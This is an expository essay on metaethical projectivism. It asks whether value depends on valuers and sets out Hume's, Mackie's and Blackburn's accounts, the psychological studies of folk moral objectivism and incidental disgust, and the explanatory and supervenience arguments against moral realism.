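# Does valuing require a valuing agent? Projectivism and the place of values in the natural world

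## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Projectivism, also called projectionism, is the view that evaluative judgments arise from our attitudes and not from detecting values in the world. Suppose someone watches a man beat a dog for fun. According to projectivists, the onlooker sees the blows, hears the yelping, feels disgust, and then calls the beating wrong, as if its wrongness could also be perceived. The idea goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, author of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and its best-known modern defender is the British philosopher Simon Blackburn. Projectivism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what evaluative judgments are. Which ones we should accept is a question for other branches.

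If projectivists are right, value seems to depend on creatures with attitudes. The question "Does valuing require a valuing agent?" has a trivial reading, on which the answer is plainly yes, and other readings that philosophers have long debated. Which reading is meant depends on some words that everyday speech doesn't distinguish.

### Value, valuing and the valuer

Value is a supposed property of things such as friendships, forests and honest answers. Valuing is the attitude of holding something to be worth having, doing or protecting, and a valuer is whatever has that attitude. Philosophers dispute whether the property exists, but nobody in this debate doubts that the attitude does.

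A person can believe that something is valuable without valuing it. Someone may be sure that opera is a great art, for example, and never care to hear one. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and believing valuable*, argues that people can also value things they do not believe to be valuable on any impersonal scale. The owner of a chipped mug might hate to lose it without thinking that it ranks anywhere among the world's good things. Philosophers disagree about what sort of attitude valuing is. The survey in *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* includes some who identify valuing with judging a thing good, and others who also require motivation and a range of emotions. The broader term "evaluative attitude" covers any state for or against something, such as a desire, an aversion or an approval.

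An attitude, like a headache, has to belong to something, so wherever valuing goes on, something is doing it. If "valuing requires a valuer" means only this, it is true but trivial. It leaves open what the valuer has to be like, and whether things have value apart from the attitude.

The trivial claim that valuing requires a valuer is about an attitude, whereas the slogan "no value without a valuer" is about a property, having value. To get from the claim to the slogan, we need a further premise, that nothing has value except by being valued. In *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, the American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1994) lists the comparisons that make the slogan look obvious, that there are no thoughts without a thinker and no deeds without a doer. He then lists cases where the pattern fails, such as law without a lawgiver and history without a historian.

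That premise may be true, but it needs an argument. Ernest Partridge and Rolston disagree about it in *Values in Nature*. Partridge thinks it follows from the concept of value, because to him the idea of something valuable to nobody is no more coherent than the idea of something bigger that isn't bigger than anything. Rolston answers that a person may discover value that was already there, and that Partridge has confused the discovery with the thing discovered.

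Someone might also object that the premise cannot hold for all value. In *The Constitution of Value*, McGinn asks whether the act of valuing itself has value. If it has none, he finds it hard to see how it could confer value on anything else. If it has some, and all value comes from being valued, then a further act of valuing must have conferred it, and so on without end. A defender of the premise will probably deny that an attitude needs value in order to confer it, just as bids at an auction set a painting's price without having a price themselves.

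### Three questions that are not trivial

With the trivial reading out of the way, these remain:

1. Would anything be valuable if there were no valuers?
2. Must a valuer be able to reflect on what it values, or is it enough to feel, or even just to respond?
3. What makes a value one creature's own and not another's?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A philosopher who thinks that value would outlast every valuer still has to say whether a mouse values anything. If a mouse does, then perhaps a guide dog does too, but that leaves open whether the dog or its trainer values the safe crossing the dog has learned to wait for.

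The question about a world without valuers is easy to misunderstand because "depends on minds" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks but is worth $1,000 only because of what people think it is worth. Cars are harder to classify, because they depend on minds to be designed and built, but a parked car does not vanish when everyone forgets about it.

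People on every side can accept that moral facts, if there are any, usually depend on minds in at least one way. Beating a dog, for example, is wrong partly because it hurts, and pain is mental. The sides disagree about whether, given the pain, the wrongness is "stance-independent", meaning that the act is wrong whatever attitudes anyone holds, or would hold on reflection, towards it. The 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* offers a parallel from psychology. That Mary believes something is a fact about her mind, but our judging that she believes it does not make it so, and we could all be mistaken.

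We are asking whether the badness of cruelty, where cruelty exists, depends on anyone being against it, and whether a landscape that no creature ever sees could be worth anything. A universe without minds would contain no cruelty, but that does not answer either question.

### The placement problem

In the earlier example of the man beating the dog, a physiologist can describe the muscle contractions, the damaged tissue and the signals in the dog's nerves. A psychologist can add the man's intentions and his enjoyment. Their joint account could be complete as science without containing the word "wrong". Yet most people would say they know the beating was wrong, which raises the question of where its wrongness belongs.

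This is the placement problem, the problem of finding a place in the natural world, meaning the world as the sciences describe it, for something we seem to know about but that the scientific description leaves out. The problem also arises outside ethics. *Naturalism and Placement* raises it about mathematical truths, and *Anti-Representationalism, Naturalism, and Placement Metaphysics* (2023) adds meaning and mind. The latter uses two terms from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who called the world as it ordinarily appears to us the "manifest image" and the world of scientific theory the "scientific image". In these terms, the problem is how the categories of the manifest image relate to those of the scientific image.

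Hume gave the classic example, a wilful murder. He wrote that if you examine it from every side, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but the vice "entirely escapes you". He had already argued that vice does not lie in the relation between the parties. A sapling that grows up and destroys the oak it sprang from stands in the same relation to its parent as a child who murders his, and nobody blames the sapling. Hume considered the objection that the sapling has no will, but answered that a will only gives the relation a different cause without changing the relation itself. He also complained that moralists move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining how the second kind could follow from the first. Projectivism begins with his proposal that we find the vice only when we look at our own feeling of disapproval.

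In *A Lecture on Ethics*, which he wrote in 1929 or 1930, Wittgenstein (1965) imagines an omniscient person who writes down every movement of every body and every state of every mind. The book would describe a murder in full physical and psychological detail, but it would contain no ethical judgment, nor anything that logically implies one, so the murder would be on the same level as the falling of a stone.

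The lecture also narrows the problem, since the book can contain many statements about what is good or right. The right road to Grantchester is the one that gets you there soonest, and which road does that is a matter of fact. Wittgenstein called such judgments relative because they presuppose a purpose. If a man plays tennis badly and says he doesn't want to play better, we leave him alone. If he tells an outrageous lie and says he doesn't want to behave better, we tell him that he ought to want to. This "ought" applies whether or not he has that purpose, and the book cannot contain judgments of this kind.

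Wittgenstein also thought that it doesn't help to move goodness and badness into the mind. His imagined book of all facts already records the horror people felt on hearing of a murder, as one more fact. Since a list of attitudes is only a list of facts about people, a projectivist can't just report that someone has an attitude, but must also explain what she is doing when she makes a value judgment.

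This is contestable mainly because a description can omit the word for something that is present. A full chemical account of a pan of soup need never use the word "soup", but the soup is still there. Much of the disagreement between the positions below is about whether wrongness is present under another name, as soup is, or missing altogether.

### The main answers

Moral realists hold that there are objective moral facts. On their view, the beating is wrong whatever anybody thinks of it. Some realists take the wrongness to be part of the natural world, for instance by identifying right action with producing happiness, while others take it to be a further kind of fact that science does not cover.

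Error theorists agree that someone who judges "the beating was wrong" is trying to say something true, but they think the judgment is untrue because nothing has the property of wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to atheists, who take talk of God to be a sincere attempt to describe reality but think it is untrue.

Expressivists hold that evaluative sentences express attitudes and do not fundamentally describe facts, and that there is therefore no evaluative property to place in the natural world. In an early and blunt relative of this view, A. J. Ayer suggested that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is much like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.

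Sensibility theorists hold that values are real features of things, but that we can explain them only by mentioning the responses they merit. A sensibility is a standing disposition to respond to certain features of situations with certain attitudes. On the closely related fitting-attitude analysis, which Rabinowicz (2013) summarises in *Value*, to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. The word "fitting" is needed because people can favour things that do not deserve it.

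Constructivists think evaluative truths are made, and follow from the standpoint of creatures who already value things. Kantian constructivists expect this standpoint to yield some moral requirements for every agent, whatever that agent cares about. Humean constructivists, such as Sharon Street, think what follows depends on the values each agent starts with. Maclure's *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* defends a version of Street's view in which evolution and shared history shape those starting values.

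Projectivism is primarily an account of where evaluative judgments come from, so it is compatible with some of these views. Blackburn combines it with expressivism, but an error theorist could accept the same account and conclude that the judgments are false.

### Feeling and reflecting

A thirsty dog feels its thirst. A woman who is fasting feels thirst too, but she can also notice that she wants to drink and ask herself whether to give in. Both have felt experience, and the woman also has reflective awareness, the ability to notice one's own attitudes and ask whether to keep them.

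Who counts as a valuer depends on whether valuing requires reflection or only felt experience. Rolston describes a mother free-tailed bat that finds her way out of a Texas cave in total darkness, catches 500 to 1,000 insects an hour and returns to nurse her own pup. He takes this as evidence that she values the insects and the pup. Nothing in his description suggests that she reflects on whether the pup matters, so she very likely counts as a valuer only if felt experience is enough. The same goes for some human beings. A man with advanced dementia may brighten whenever he hears a certain song but be unable to ask whether that pleasure belongs in the life he once wanted. Partridge requires an evaluator to be at least sentient, that is, capable of feeling, and leaves open whether it must also be self-conscious.

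### What is good for a thing and what it values

People needed vitamin B1 long before anyone had heard of it. It was good for them, in the sense that it benefited them, but if valuing is an attitude, it is hard to see how they could have valued it. Rolston, who gives this example, suggests that perhaps we do value such things without knowing of them. People can also value things that do not benefit them. Smokers value cigarettes that harm them, and in an example from Partridge, someone who commends Jones for his kindness to Smith values something that benefits neither Jones nor himself.

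Plants are hard to place on either side of the gap. Rolston grants that nothing matters to a tree, but he thinks things matter for it, since sunlight benefits it and an elk rubbing its antlers on the bark injures it. Partridge doubts even this. A lawn that "wants" water seems to him closer to a car that "wants" a wash than to a thirsty dog. He also describes a desert lake with no outlet. When the lake is overfull, it spreads and so evaporates faster, and when it is low, it shrinks and so evaporates more slowly. If a tendency to maintain itself were enough to give a thing a good of its own, the lake would apparently have one.

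For Rolston, an organism differs from an inert rock because genetic information guides its growth and self-repair. He holds that a plant values what it uses, though not consciously. He counts even a species as a kind of valuer, and he finds value in ecosystems and in the Earth as a whole. Distinguishing "good for" from "valued by" does not refute him, but it makes clear that he has to show that benefiting from something, as a plant does, already amounts to valuing it.

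Low oil is bad for the car's engine, but Partridge and Rolston agree that the standard by which a car counts as good comes from its makers and drivers. For the standard to be the car's own, the car might have to suffer when things went badly, endorse the standard on reflection, or get it from its own constitution rather than from a designer. These tests give different results. A wild tree gets its standard from its own constitution, but as far as anyone knows it neither suffers nor reflects. A child who has taken over her parents' contempt for the neighbours may feel it as strongly as they do without ever having asked herself whether to keep it.

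## How feelings are said to be projected onto the world

Hume located the vice of a murder in the onlooker's disapproval. But people who condemn a murder think they are describing the murder, not their own feelings. Projectivists therefore have to explain how a feeling in the onlooker comes to look like a feature of the act.

### Jane and the cat

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism*, Richard Joyce treats projectivism as a causal account of moral experience. His example is Jane, who sees two youths hurting a cat and thinks, "That is impermissible."

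The causal story starts with an event in the natural world. The youths do certain things and the cat suffers, all of which we can describe without moral words. Some realists would object at this point that the wrongness was there before Jane arrived, because they identify wrongness with causing needless suffering.

Jane then sees the youths and hears the cat's howls, but according to projectivists she learns nothing about permissibility through her senses. A realist may think that she can see the cruelty itself, much as a good chess player sees that a king is in trouble.

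She also infers things she can't observe directly, such as the cat's pain and the youths' intentions. Her disapproval depends on these beliefs, and she would probably stop disapproving if she learned that the youths were pulling a fish hook out of the cat's paw. Both sides accept this, but a realist may add that Jane also infers from the pain and the intentions that the act is wrong.

Projectivists say that these perceptions and beliefs prompt Jane to feel disapproval. Realists agree that she feels it, but many say she does so because she has already recognised that the act is wrong. Other realists accept that the emotion comes first and say that she notices the wrongness through it, as a hiker's fear may alert her to a loose ledge before she has thought about it. Projectivists reject this account too, because they think there is no wrongness for Jane to notice.

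Finally, Jane "projects" her disapproval onto her experience of the world and judges that the act is impermissible. Her emotion leads her to attribute this quality to the act; she hasn't tracked a real feature of it. Joyce doesn't mean that Jane sees the impermissibility in the way she sees that the cat is brown. "Projects" is a metaphor, and projectivists disagree about what literally happens at this step.

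### Hume, Mackie and Blackburn

One of the two passages in Hume that inspired the metaphor of projection is about causation. When one billiard ball strikes another, we think that the second has to move. Hume could observe only that such movements regularly follow such blows. After enough repetitions, he thought, we feel our minds pass from seeing the blow to expecting the movement, and we mistake this feeling for a necessity in the balls. In the *Treatise*, he explained this mistake by the mind's "great propensity to spread itself on external objects". Later in the same book he compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the science of his day took to be perceptions in the mind, not qualities in objects.

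The other passage, which is about value, comes from *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where Hume contrasted reason with "taste", which for him included moral feeling. He held that reason discovers objects as they are in nature, while taste produces what he called a new creation by "gilding and staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment". Spreading sounds like a mistake about where something is, but gilding need not be a mistake, since a person can gild a frame without believing that it is solid gold.

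The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie developed the idea that projection involves a mistake. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he imagines someone who is disgusted by a fungus and comes to believe that the fungus itself has a quality of foulness in addition to its natural properties. Mackie preferred the word "objectification" to "projection", though he used both for the same process. He thought that in ethics this process leads us to call something good because we want it, and then to believe that we want it because it is good. He also thought that people have a motive for keeping this belief. They want moral judgments to restrain others as well as themselves, including people not inclined to comply, and objective validity would give the judgments the authority to do so.

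On Mackie's view, Jane falsely believes that impermissibility is part of the fabric of the world. Projection alone does not show that her belief is false, because a belief with an emotional origin can still be true. Mackie's case against objective values rests on other arguments, including the argument from queerness, which is that such values would be unlike anything else we know of. He uses projection to explain why so many people believe in objective values even though none exist.

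Blackburn gives a similar causal account, but without the false belief. *Further Problems with Projectivism* (Pölzler, 2015) quotes a passage in which he writes that natural features of things cause our sentiments, and that we then describe the world as if it contained features answering to those sentiments, as the niceness of an ice cream answers to the pleasure it gives. Someone who calls an ice cream nice is usually not mistaken about what is in it.

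In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn compares an ethical agent to a device. Its input is a representation of an action, a character or a situation as having certain properties. Its output is an attitude, a pressure on attitudes, or a tendency to favour some policies and choices over others. Blackburn calls the function from inputs to outputs an ethical sensibility. Jane's sensibility takes in "two youths are hurting a cat for fun" and produces disapproval, perhaps along with a readiness to shout at them and think badly of anyone who laughs. Another person could take in the same representation and be amused. When Jane says that the act is impermissible, she voices her disapproval and puts it forward for others to share or dispute. She is not proposing a theory about an extra property of the act, so her remark can't be mistaken in that way.

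This is probably why Blackburn once conceded that "projectivism" was not an entirely happy term for his position. The word suggests a mistake, as when a miserable person finds the weather miserable, and that fits Mackie's view better than Blackburn's. Joyce complains that Blackburn has done little to replace the metaphor with a precise literal hypothesis. The device partly answers this complaint by making clear what goes in and what comes out, but it does not explain why disapproving of the youths should feel to Jane like finding something out about them.

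### Views that people often run together

As Joyce argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a philosopher can accept projectivism, noncognitivism, expressivism or quasi-realism without accepting the others. Readers tend to treat projectivism, noncognitivism and quasi-realism as one position because Blackburn is usually classed as holding all three. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgments are not beliefs but other states, such as disapproval. Expressivists hold that moral sentences express such states rather than beliefs. Quasi-realism is Blackburn's project of showing that someone who starts from projectivism may still speak of moral truth, fact and error.

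Projectivism does not imply noncognitivism. Emotion is central to Jane's story, but her moral judgment could still be a belief that the emotion produces. If her projection deceives her, she believes that the act is impermissible, and she asserts this belief when she says so. Mackie was a projectivist of this sort. But Jane might not be deceived, just as someone who sees a stick in water as bent can still know that it is straight.

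A projectivist doesn't have to be an anti-realist. Someone could accept everything Joyce says about Jane and then identify impermissibility with an act's power to make Jane disapprove, or to make people disapprove in some specified ideal circumstances. Hurting a cat may well have that power, and if it does, her judgment is true. Whether this view counts as realism depends on what kind of independence from minds a realist has to claim. This view would not make impermissibility stance-independent, because people's attitudes define the power.

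A philosopher can also be a noncognitivist without being a projectivist, by thinking that moral sentences work like commands while having no opinion about how moral experience arises. Quasi-realism is harder to separate from projectivism, because Blackburn defined it as explaining why our talk takes the form it does if projectivism is true. Joyce suggests a wider definition, on which an error theorist could also be a quasi-realist by showing that people who know that nothing is morally wrong may reasonably keep using the word "wrong".

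Psychologists could therefore confirm every step of the story about Jane without showing which of Mackie, Blackburn and the philosopher who believes in powers is right. But if the story were false, all three would lose their account of where her judgment came from.

### Projection as a psychological hypothesis

In *Is Moral Projectivism Empirically Tractable?* (2009), Joyce reduced projectivism to a minimal version that makes two claims about people. They experience morality as an objective aspect of the world, and this experience originates in an affective attitude, such as an emotion, rather than in perception. Pölzler calls these the experiential hypothesis and the causal hypothesis. Metaphysical projectivists add that the world contains no such moral features, nihilistic projectivists that moral judgments are therefore in error, and noncognitivist projectivists that moral judgments are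 not attempts to describe such features.

Joyce uses "objective" to mean independent of the mental states of the person having the experience. This is weaker than stance-independence. Sally's sadness depends on her mind, but it is objective for everyone else because it doesn't depend on theirs. Joyce also uses "experience" broadly, so that it need not be a sensation or a settled belief. He describes a man who, after therapy for a fear of spiders, no longer believes that they are dangerous, but who can't help thinking that a daddy-long-legs is dangerous when he finds one in the bath. People might experience morality as objective in the same way, including people who reject its objectivity when they do philosophy.

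The causal hypothesis can be true only if the attitude that starts the process does not already contain a moral judgment. Some philosophers and psychologists think that emotions involve appraisals, so that being angry with the youths partly consists in judging that they have done something wrong. If so, a projectivist who explains Jane's judgment by her anger explains one moral judgment by another. Pölzler points out that this would refute the hypothesis without any experiment on what causes moral experience. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that the emotions in question do not contain moral judgments, and criticizes the evidence for the hypothesis.

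Projectivists usually support the causal hypothesis by arguing that emotions are the main cause of moral judgments. Pölzler doubts that they are, and he thinks the argument would be weak even if they were, because a person's judgment that an act is wrong and her sense that its wrongness is objective could have different causes. A projectivist has to assume that the same attitude produces both. If it does, the more firmly people hold a moral judgment, the more objective it should seem to them. One early study found this pattern, but two later ones did not.

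### Do people experience moral claims as objective?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, ran three experiments on how objective people take their ethical beliefs to be. They told participants that someone else had denied a statement the participants had accepted, for example that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, and asked whether one of the two had to be mistaken. They counted participants who said yes as more objectivist than those who thought neither side need be wrong. According to Beebe's summary, people rated ethical statements as more objective than statements about convention or taste, and almost as objective as scientific ones. But the ratings varied a good deal with the person and the issue. Participants gave more objectivist answers about opening fire on a crowded street than about abortion or stem cell research.

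Joyce does not think that studies of this kind test the experiential hypothesis, since the experimenters asked what people believed about morality, not how they experienced it. The man in the bathroom, for example, would say if asked that spiders are harmless. Pölzler thinks instead that the questions mix up two issues, whether moral sentences are meant to state facts and whether there are any such facts. An error theorist would answer yes to the first and no to the second.

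To address such worries, Pölzler and Wright (2019) designed a new survey in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* that gave participants a wider range of metaethical positions to choose from. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues, and roughly three quarters favoured some form of anti-realism. Many thought that moral truth depends on their own beliefs or on those dominant in their culture. However, the online and student samples were probably less religious than the general population, so the figure may not hold more widely.

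Other experimenters have found more objectivism. In some earlier studies, participants were more willing to say that both sides could be right when the disagreement was with someone from a remote culture or another planet. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, suspected that participants had assumed the alien didn't understand what the harmful action was. When they varied the alien's capacity to understand it and made other changes to the design, they found high rates of objectivism. Pölzler reinterpreted four early studies and concludes that most people are pluralists, who treat some moral issues as objective and others not. That would explain some of the conflict, since Sousa and colleagues asked about harmful acts, where objectivist answers are most common anyway.

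Introspection does not settle the question either. To many people, moral reasons seem binding whatever they want, and some philosophers take this felt authority as a reason to favour realism or error theory. Horgan and Timmons (2018), in *Gripped by authority*, dispute the inference. If a demand can feel authoritative without seeming to be a fact in the world, then Jane's sense that the youths must stop is not by itself evidence for the experiential hypothesis.

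If most ordinary moral thinkers do not believe in objective values about most issues, this would weaken Mackie's view the most, because he accuses them of an error that fewer of them would be making. It would weaken Blackburn's view less. He set out to explain why people talk as though values were objective, and he would have less to explain if they did so only about cruelty and murder. Surveys of belief do not affect Hume's proposal about causes, because someone could project an attitude without holding any theory about the result.

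Pölzler does find some evidence in this research about what causes moral experience. Participants who gave less objectivist answers tended to be more open to other people's moral views. They tried to make sense of whoever had disagreed with them, while one objectivist wrote that the other person "obviously has no values". The less objectivist participants also did better on a puzzle about a stack of five blocks, in which the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. They had to say whether a green block is definitely directly on top of one that isn't green. It is, because if the third block is green, it rests on the fourth, and if it is not, the second rests on it. Solving the puzzle requires considering both possibilities in turn, an ability that is fairly stable in adults. Pölzler infers that this ability probably affects how objective morality seems to people, and not the other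 way round, so that something other than emotion helps to produce moral experience.

This is a correlation, and Pölzler calls the evidence small and partly controversial. A projectivist can also reply that readily imagining another point of view may make people disapprove less fiercely, in which case their reasoning affects their moral experience by first changing the emotion.

### Does disgust make moral judgments harsher?

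If feelings colour what we judge, an experimenter can perhaps change a judgment by adding a feeling. Disgust is convenient for this because bad smells, filth and rotting food arouse it without anyone having done wrong. In well-known experiments from 2008, Schnall and colleagues sprayed a room with a foul smell, sat people at a filthy desk or showed them a film scene with a revolting toilet, and asked how wrong various acts were. Other writers often cited the results as evidence that emotion drives moral judgment, but Pölzler thinks they exaggerated. In the smell experiment, the mild smell made judgments significantly harsher for only two of the four acts, and the strong smell for only one, by an average of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

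Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters induced disgust unrelated to the acts being judged. They found a very small effect: the groups differed by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.3% of the variation in moral judgments. The effect averaged 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies were more likely to be published if they found an effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01.

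They also suspect that even 0.11 is too high. Someone who has to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, and carry that disapproval over to the next question. The experimenter then can't tell whether disgust or moral disapproval made the answers harsher.

Disgusting smells and tastes seemed to affect moral judgment more than pictures or memories did, largely because of one study. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water, and found that the bitter drink made moral judgments harsher by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). Participants drank Swedish Bitters, fruit punch or water, then rated the wrongness of six acts from 0 to 100, including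 a man cooking and eating his dead dog and a politician condemning corruption while taking bribes.

People rated the bitters 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, but the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the punch. In one analysis, judgments were about three points harsher after the bitters than after water, a statistically significant difference. The punch had at least as large an effect, though hardly anyone found it disgusting, so Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any real effect may come from drinking something with a flavour. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists their study as the only attempt to repeat the bitter-drink experiment, and classes it as a failure.

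An average near zero could hide effects in opposite directions. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Mancini, 2025) describes an older experiment by Tobia, Chapman and Stich in which Lysol, a cleaning product, led students to give higher moral ratings whether they imagined themselves as the actor or as an observer. It led philosophers to give higher ratings as actors but lower ones as observers. Because the effects depend so much on who is answering and from what point of view, they are weak support for a simple rule that disgust makes moral judgments harsher.

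Together, these results undermine the strong claim that unrelated emotions regularly change people's moral verdicts. They are weaker evidence against the story about Jane, because she disapproves of the youths for what they are doing to the cat, whereas the disgust in these experiments came from a smell or a drink. A projectivist can accept that people are good at keeping such unrelated feelings out of their moral judgments. Landy and Goodwin themselves say that other emotions, such as anger, may account for most of emotion's influence on moral judgment.

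The closest experimental counterpart to Hume's "new creation" would be people condemning something innocent merely because they feel disgusted. Landy and Goodwin found 13 studies that tested for this, with an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was 0.33 in the published studies and 0.14 in the unpublished ones, where it was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that disgust can have this effect, but the studies are few and have the same faults as the others.

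There is also evidence that disgust can follow a moral judgment. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which people who had read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving", and to choose a cleaning product when offered a gift. This fits the realist's order of events in Jane's story, where she feels as she does because she has already judged the act wrong. It does not rule out the projectivist's order, because judgments and feelings could each cause the other.

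This bears most directly on minimal projectivism, and so on Hume, whose theory was about what causes what in the mind. Mackie also depends on minimal projectivism, but only to explain how the error arises. Blackburn's version is harder to test this way because the outputs of his device include settled policies and standing preferences as well as passing emotions. A person may firmly oppose bank robbery without feeling anything when a psychologist mentions it. His version fits so many possible results that such experiments can't do much to support it either.

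Joyce has proposed a more modest version of the causal claim. He allows that people often make moral judgments without projecting anything, and applies the projectivist account only to a privileged class of emotional judgments. He suggests that someone who had never made such a judgment would not fully have moral concepts. A person who had never felt guilt, for example, would not really understand what guilt is, much as a colour-blind person may use the word "red" without fully grasping it.

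The restriction makes the hypothesis easier to believe but less useful. Two of the best-known arguments from projection to anti-realism depend on projection in all or most moral judgments, and Pölzler notes that the restricted version can't support them. He also doubts that the restricted version is true, because people who were more open to other views tended to give less objectivist answers even about robbing a bank, a topic he presumes stirs emotion. But Joyce's claim is partly about how people acquire moral concepts, and adults who answer questions about bank robbers acquired theirs long ago.

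## The arguments that values are projected, not found

The whole causal story about Jane could be true even if the youths really had done wrong, so projectivists need some reason to think that there was no wrongness for her to find. They have five main arguments for this.

### Do moral facts explain anything?

In *Ethics and observation* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman asked whether people can test moral principles against the world as physicists test their theories. He compared a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," with a passer-by who sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. Neither has to reason their way to the judgement, but both depend on what they already believe, since someone who had never heard of protons would see only a trail.

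Harman therefore accepted that people make moral observations, but he thought we explain them differently. To explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to suppose that a proton crossed the chamber and caused the trail. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need the children, the petrol, the cat and her moral sensibility. If we add that the act really was wrong, we seem to explain nothing more. A lecture handout from Harvard University (2022) gives the underlying principle: an observation is "abductive evidence" for a fact if and only if the fact is part of the best explanation of the observation. The argument then runs:

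1. An observation is evidence for a fact only if that fact is part of the best explanation of someone's making the observation.
2. The best explanation of a moral observation mentions the non-moral facts of the case and the observer's psychology, but no moral facts.
3. So moral observations are not evidence for moral facts.

This leads to projectivism only if we have no other evidence for moral facts and the observer's sensibility is enough to explain why she believes in them.

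Harman considered the possibility that the children burned the cat precisely because doing so was wrong, so that the wrongness would seem to explain what they did. He answered that their belief that it was wrong would explain the act just as well, whether or not the belief was true. Mathematics is a harder case for his argument, because nobody perceives the number 12 either. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, and Harman could find no similar use for purely moral assumptions.

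In *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), Blackburn imagines a realist who says that people feel the proper horror at the Nazi camps only once they are satisfied that what happened there was wrong. A quasi-realist replies that this adds a "fifth wheel". The quasi-realist takes in what happened and moves straight to horror, whereas the realist first consults a separate realm of duties and permissions and feels horror in light of what he finds there.

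The best-known reply to Harman comes from Nicholas Sturgeon. According to *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline, 2015), Sturgeon thought that the contrast convinces only people who already trust the physicist's theory and distrust the passer-by's morality. If the physicist were wrong about particles, protons would not explain his thought either. Sturgeon therefore asks us to suppose that ordinary moral beliefs are roughly true, and to consider whether the passer-by would have judged the same if the act had not been wrong. The children would then have had to be doing something else, such as pouring water on the cat to clean its fur. She would not have condemned that, so her judgment seems to depend on whether the act is wrong. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) include another of Sturgeon's examples, that Hitler would not have ordered the exterminations if he had not been morally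 depraved.

But a falling barometer passes the same test. If it had not fallen, the air pressure would have been different and there would have been no storm, yet the barometer does not explain the storm. Wrongness might likewise accompany the features that caused the judgment without helping to cause it.

Sturgeon's allies offer direct examples of moral explanation. They say that honesty creates trust and that racial oppression caused protest in apartheid South Africa. Blackburn replies that people's attitudes to their treatment explain the protest better. But the obvious reason black South Africans thought they were oppressed is that they were. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the natural features underlying a quality such as rudeness fully explain its apparent effects. Sturgeon answers that this reasoning would also eliminate mental states and DNA, since we could say that the underlying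 particles explain all of their effects.

Cline accepts that oppression causes protest but doubts that this helps Sturgeon. Thick terms such as "oppressive" and "honest" seem to describe and evaluate at once, unlike thin terms such as "good" and "wrong". Cline relies on Pekka Väyrynen's argument that the evaluation is not part of a thick term's literal meaning. The test is whether an implication survives when a statement becomes a question. "Anna regrets drinking instant coffee" implies that she drank it and feels bad about it. "Does Anna regret drinking instant coffee?" still implies that she drank it, so the speaker takes this for granted, and it is not part of what the original sentence asserts. Similarly, a person who asks whether a show was lewd usually conveys as much disapproval of lewdness as someone who says it was. If Väyrynen is right, "oppression caused protest" may be a purely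 descriptive explanation. Sturgeon would then need examples with thin terms, and "apartheid fell because it was wrong" is much less convincing.

The force of Harman's argument depends on the kind of realism it is aimed at. A realist who identifies wrongness with causing needless suffering can say that wrongness explains the passer-by's judgment, because the suffering explains it. Harman answered his own challenge in roughly this way, by reducing moral properties to descriptive ones. A non-naturalist, who thinks moral facts are not natural and cause nothing, has to deny that we need explanatory evidence for them and say what other kind of evidence we have.

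### Why can't duplicates differ in value?

Suppose two nurses tell two frightened patients the same lie, with the same motives and results, and in circumstances that match in every detail. If one lie was wrong, so was the other. Philosophers say that the moral "supervenes" on the natural, meaning that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ naturally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* emphasises, this states a pattern and does not explain it. Blackburn has argued since 1971 that projectivists can explain the pattern and realists can't:

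1. Anyone who understands moral words knows that things alike in every natural respect are alike in every moral respect.
2. No natural description, however full, entails a moral verdict by the meanings of the words alone.
3. Projectivists can explain why both of these are true, and realists cannot.
4. So we have a reason to prefer projectivism.

Together, the two premises raise a puzzle. Let D be the complete natural description of the nurse's lie. Since D entails no verdict, we can imagine without contradiction one world in which every lie that fits D is wrong, and another in which every such lie is permissible. But the principle about duplicates forbids what Blackburn calls a mixed world, in which one lie that fits D is wrong and another is permissible. If D can go with wrongness in one world and with permissibility in another, why can't it go with both in the same world? In *An Ethical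 Dialogue*, his quasi-realist suggests that the realist's moral properties might "flit about, alighting on some things but not others".

Projectivists say that we make moral judgements to guide choices, and that we can guide them only by the natural features of our options. Someone could condemn every lie that fits a given natural description, or permit them all, but nobody could follow their advice if they condemned one lie and permitted its exact duplicate.

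This explanation is incomplete because people can feel differently about two things even when they can find no difference between them. A projectivist has to show that someone who expresses such feelings in moral words is misusing the words, not just being capricious. *Saving Moral Realism*, an essay against Blackburn's projectivism, denies that projectivists have any advantage over realists here.

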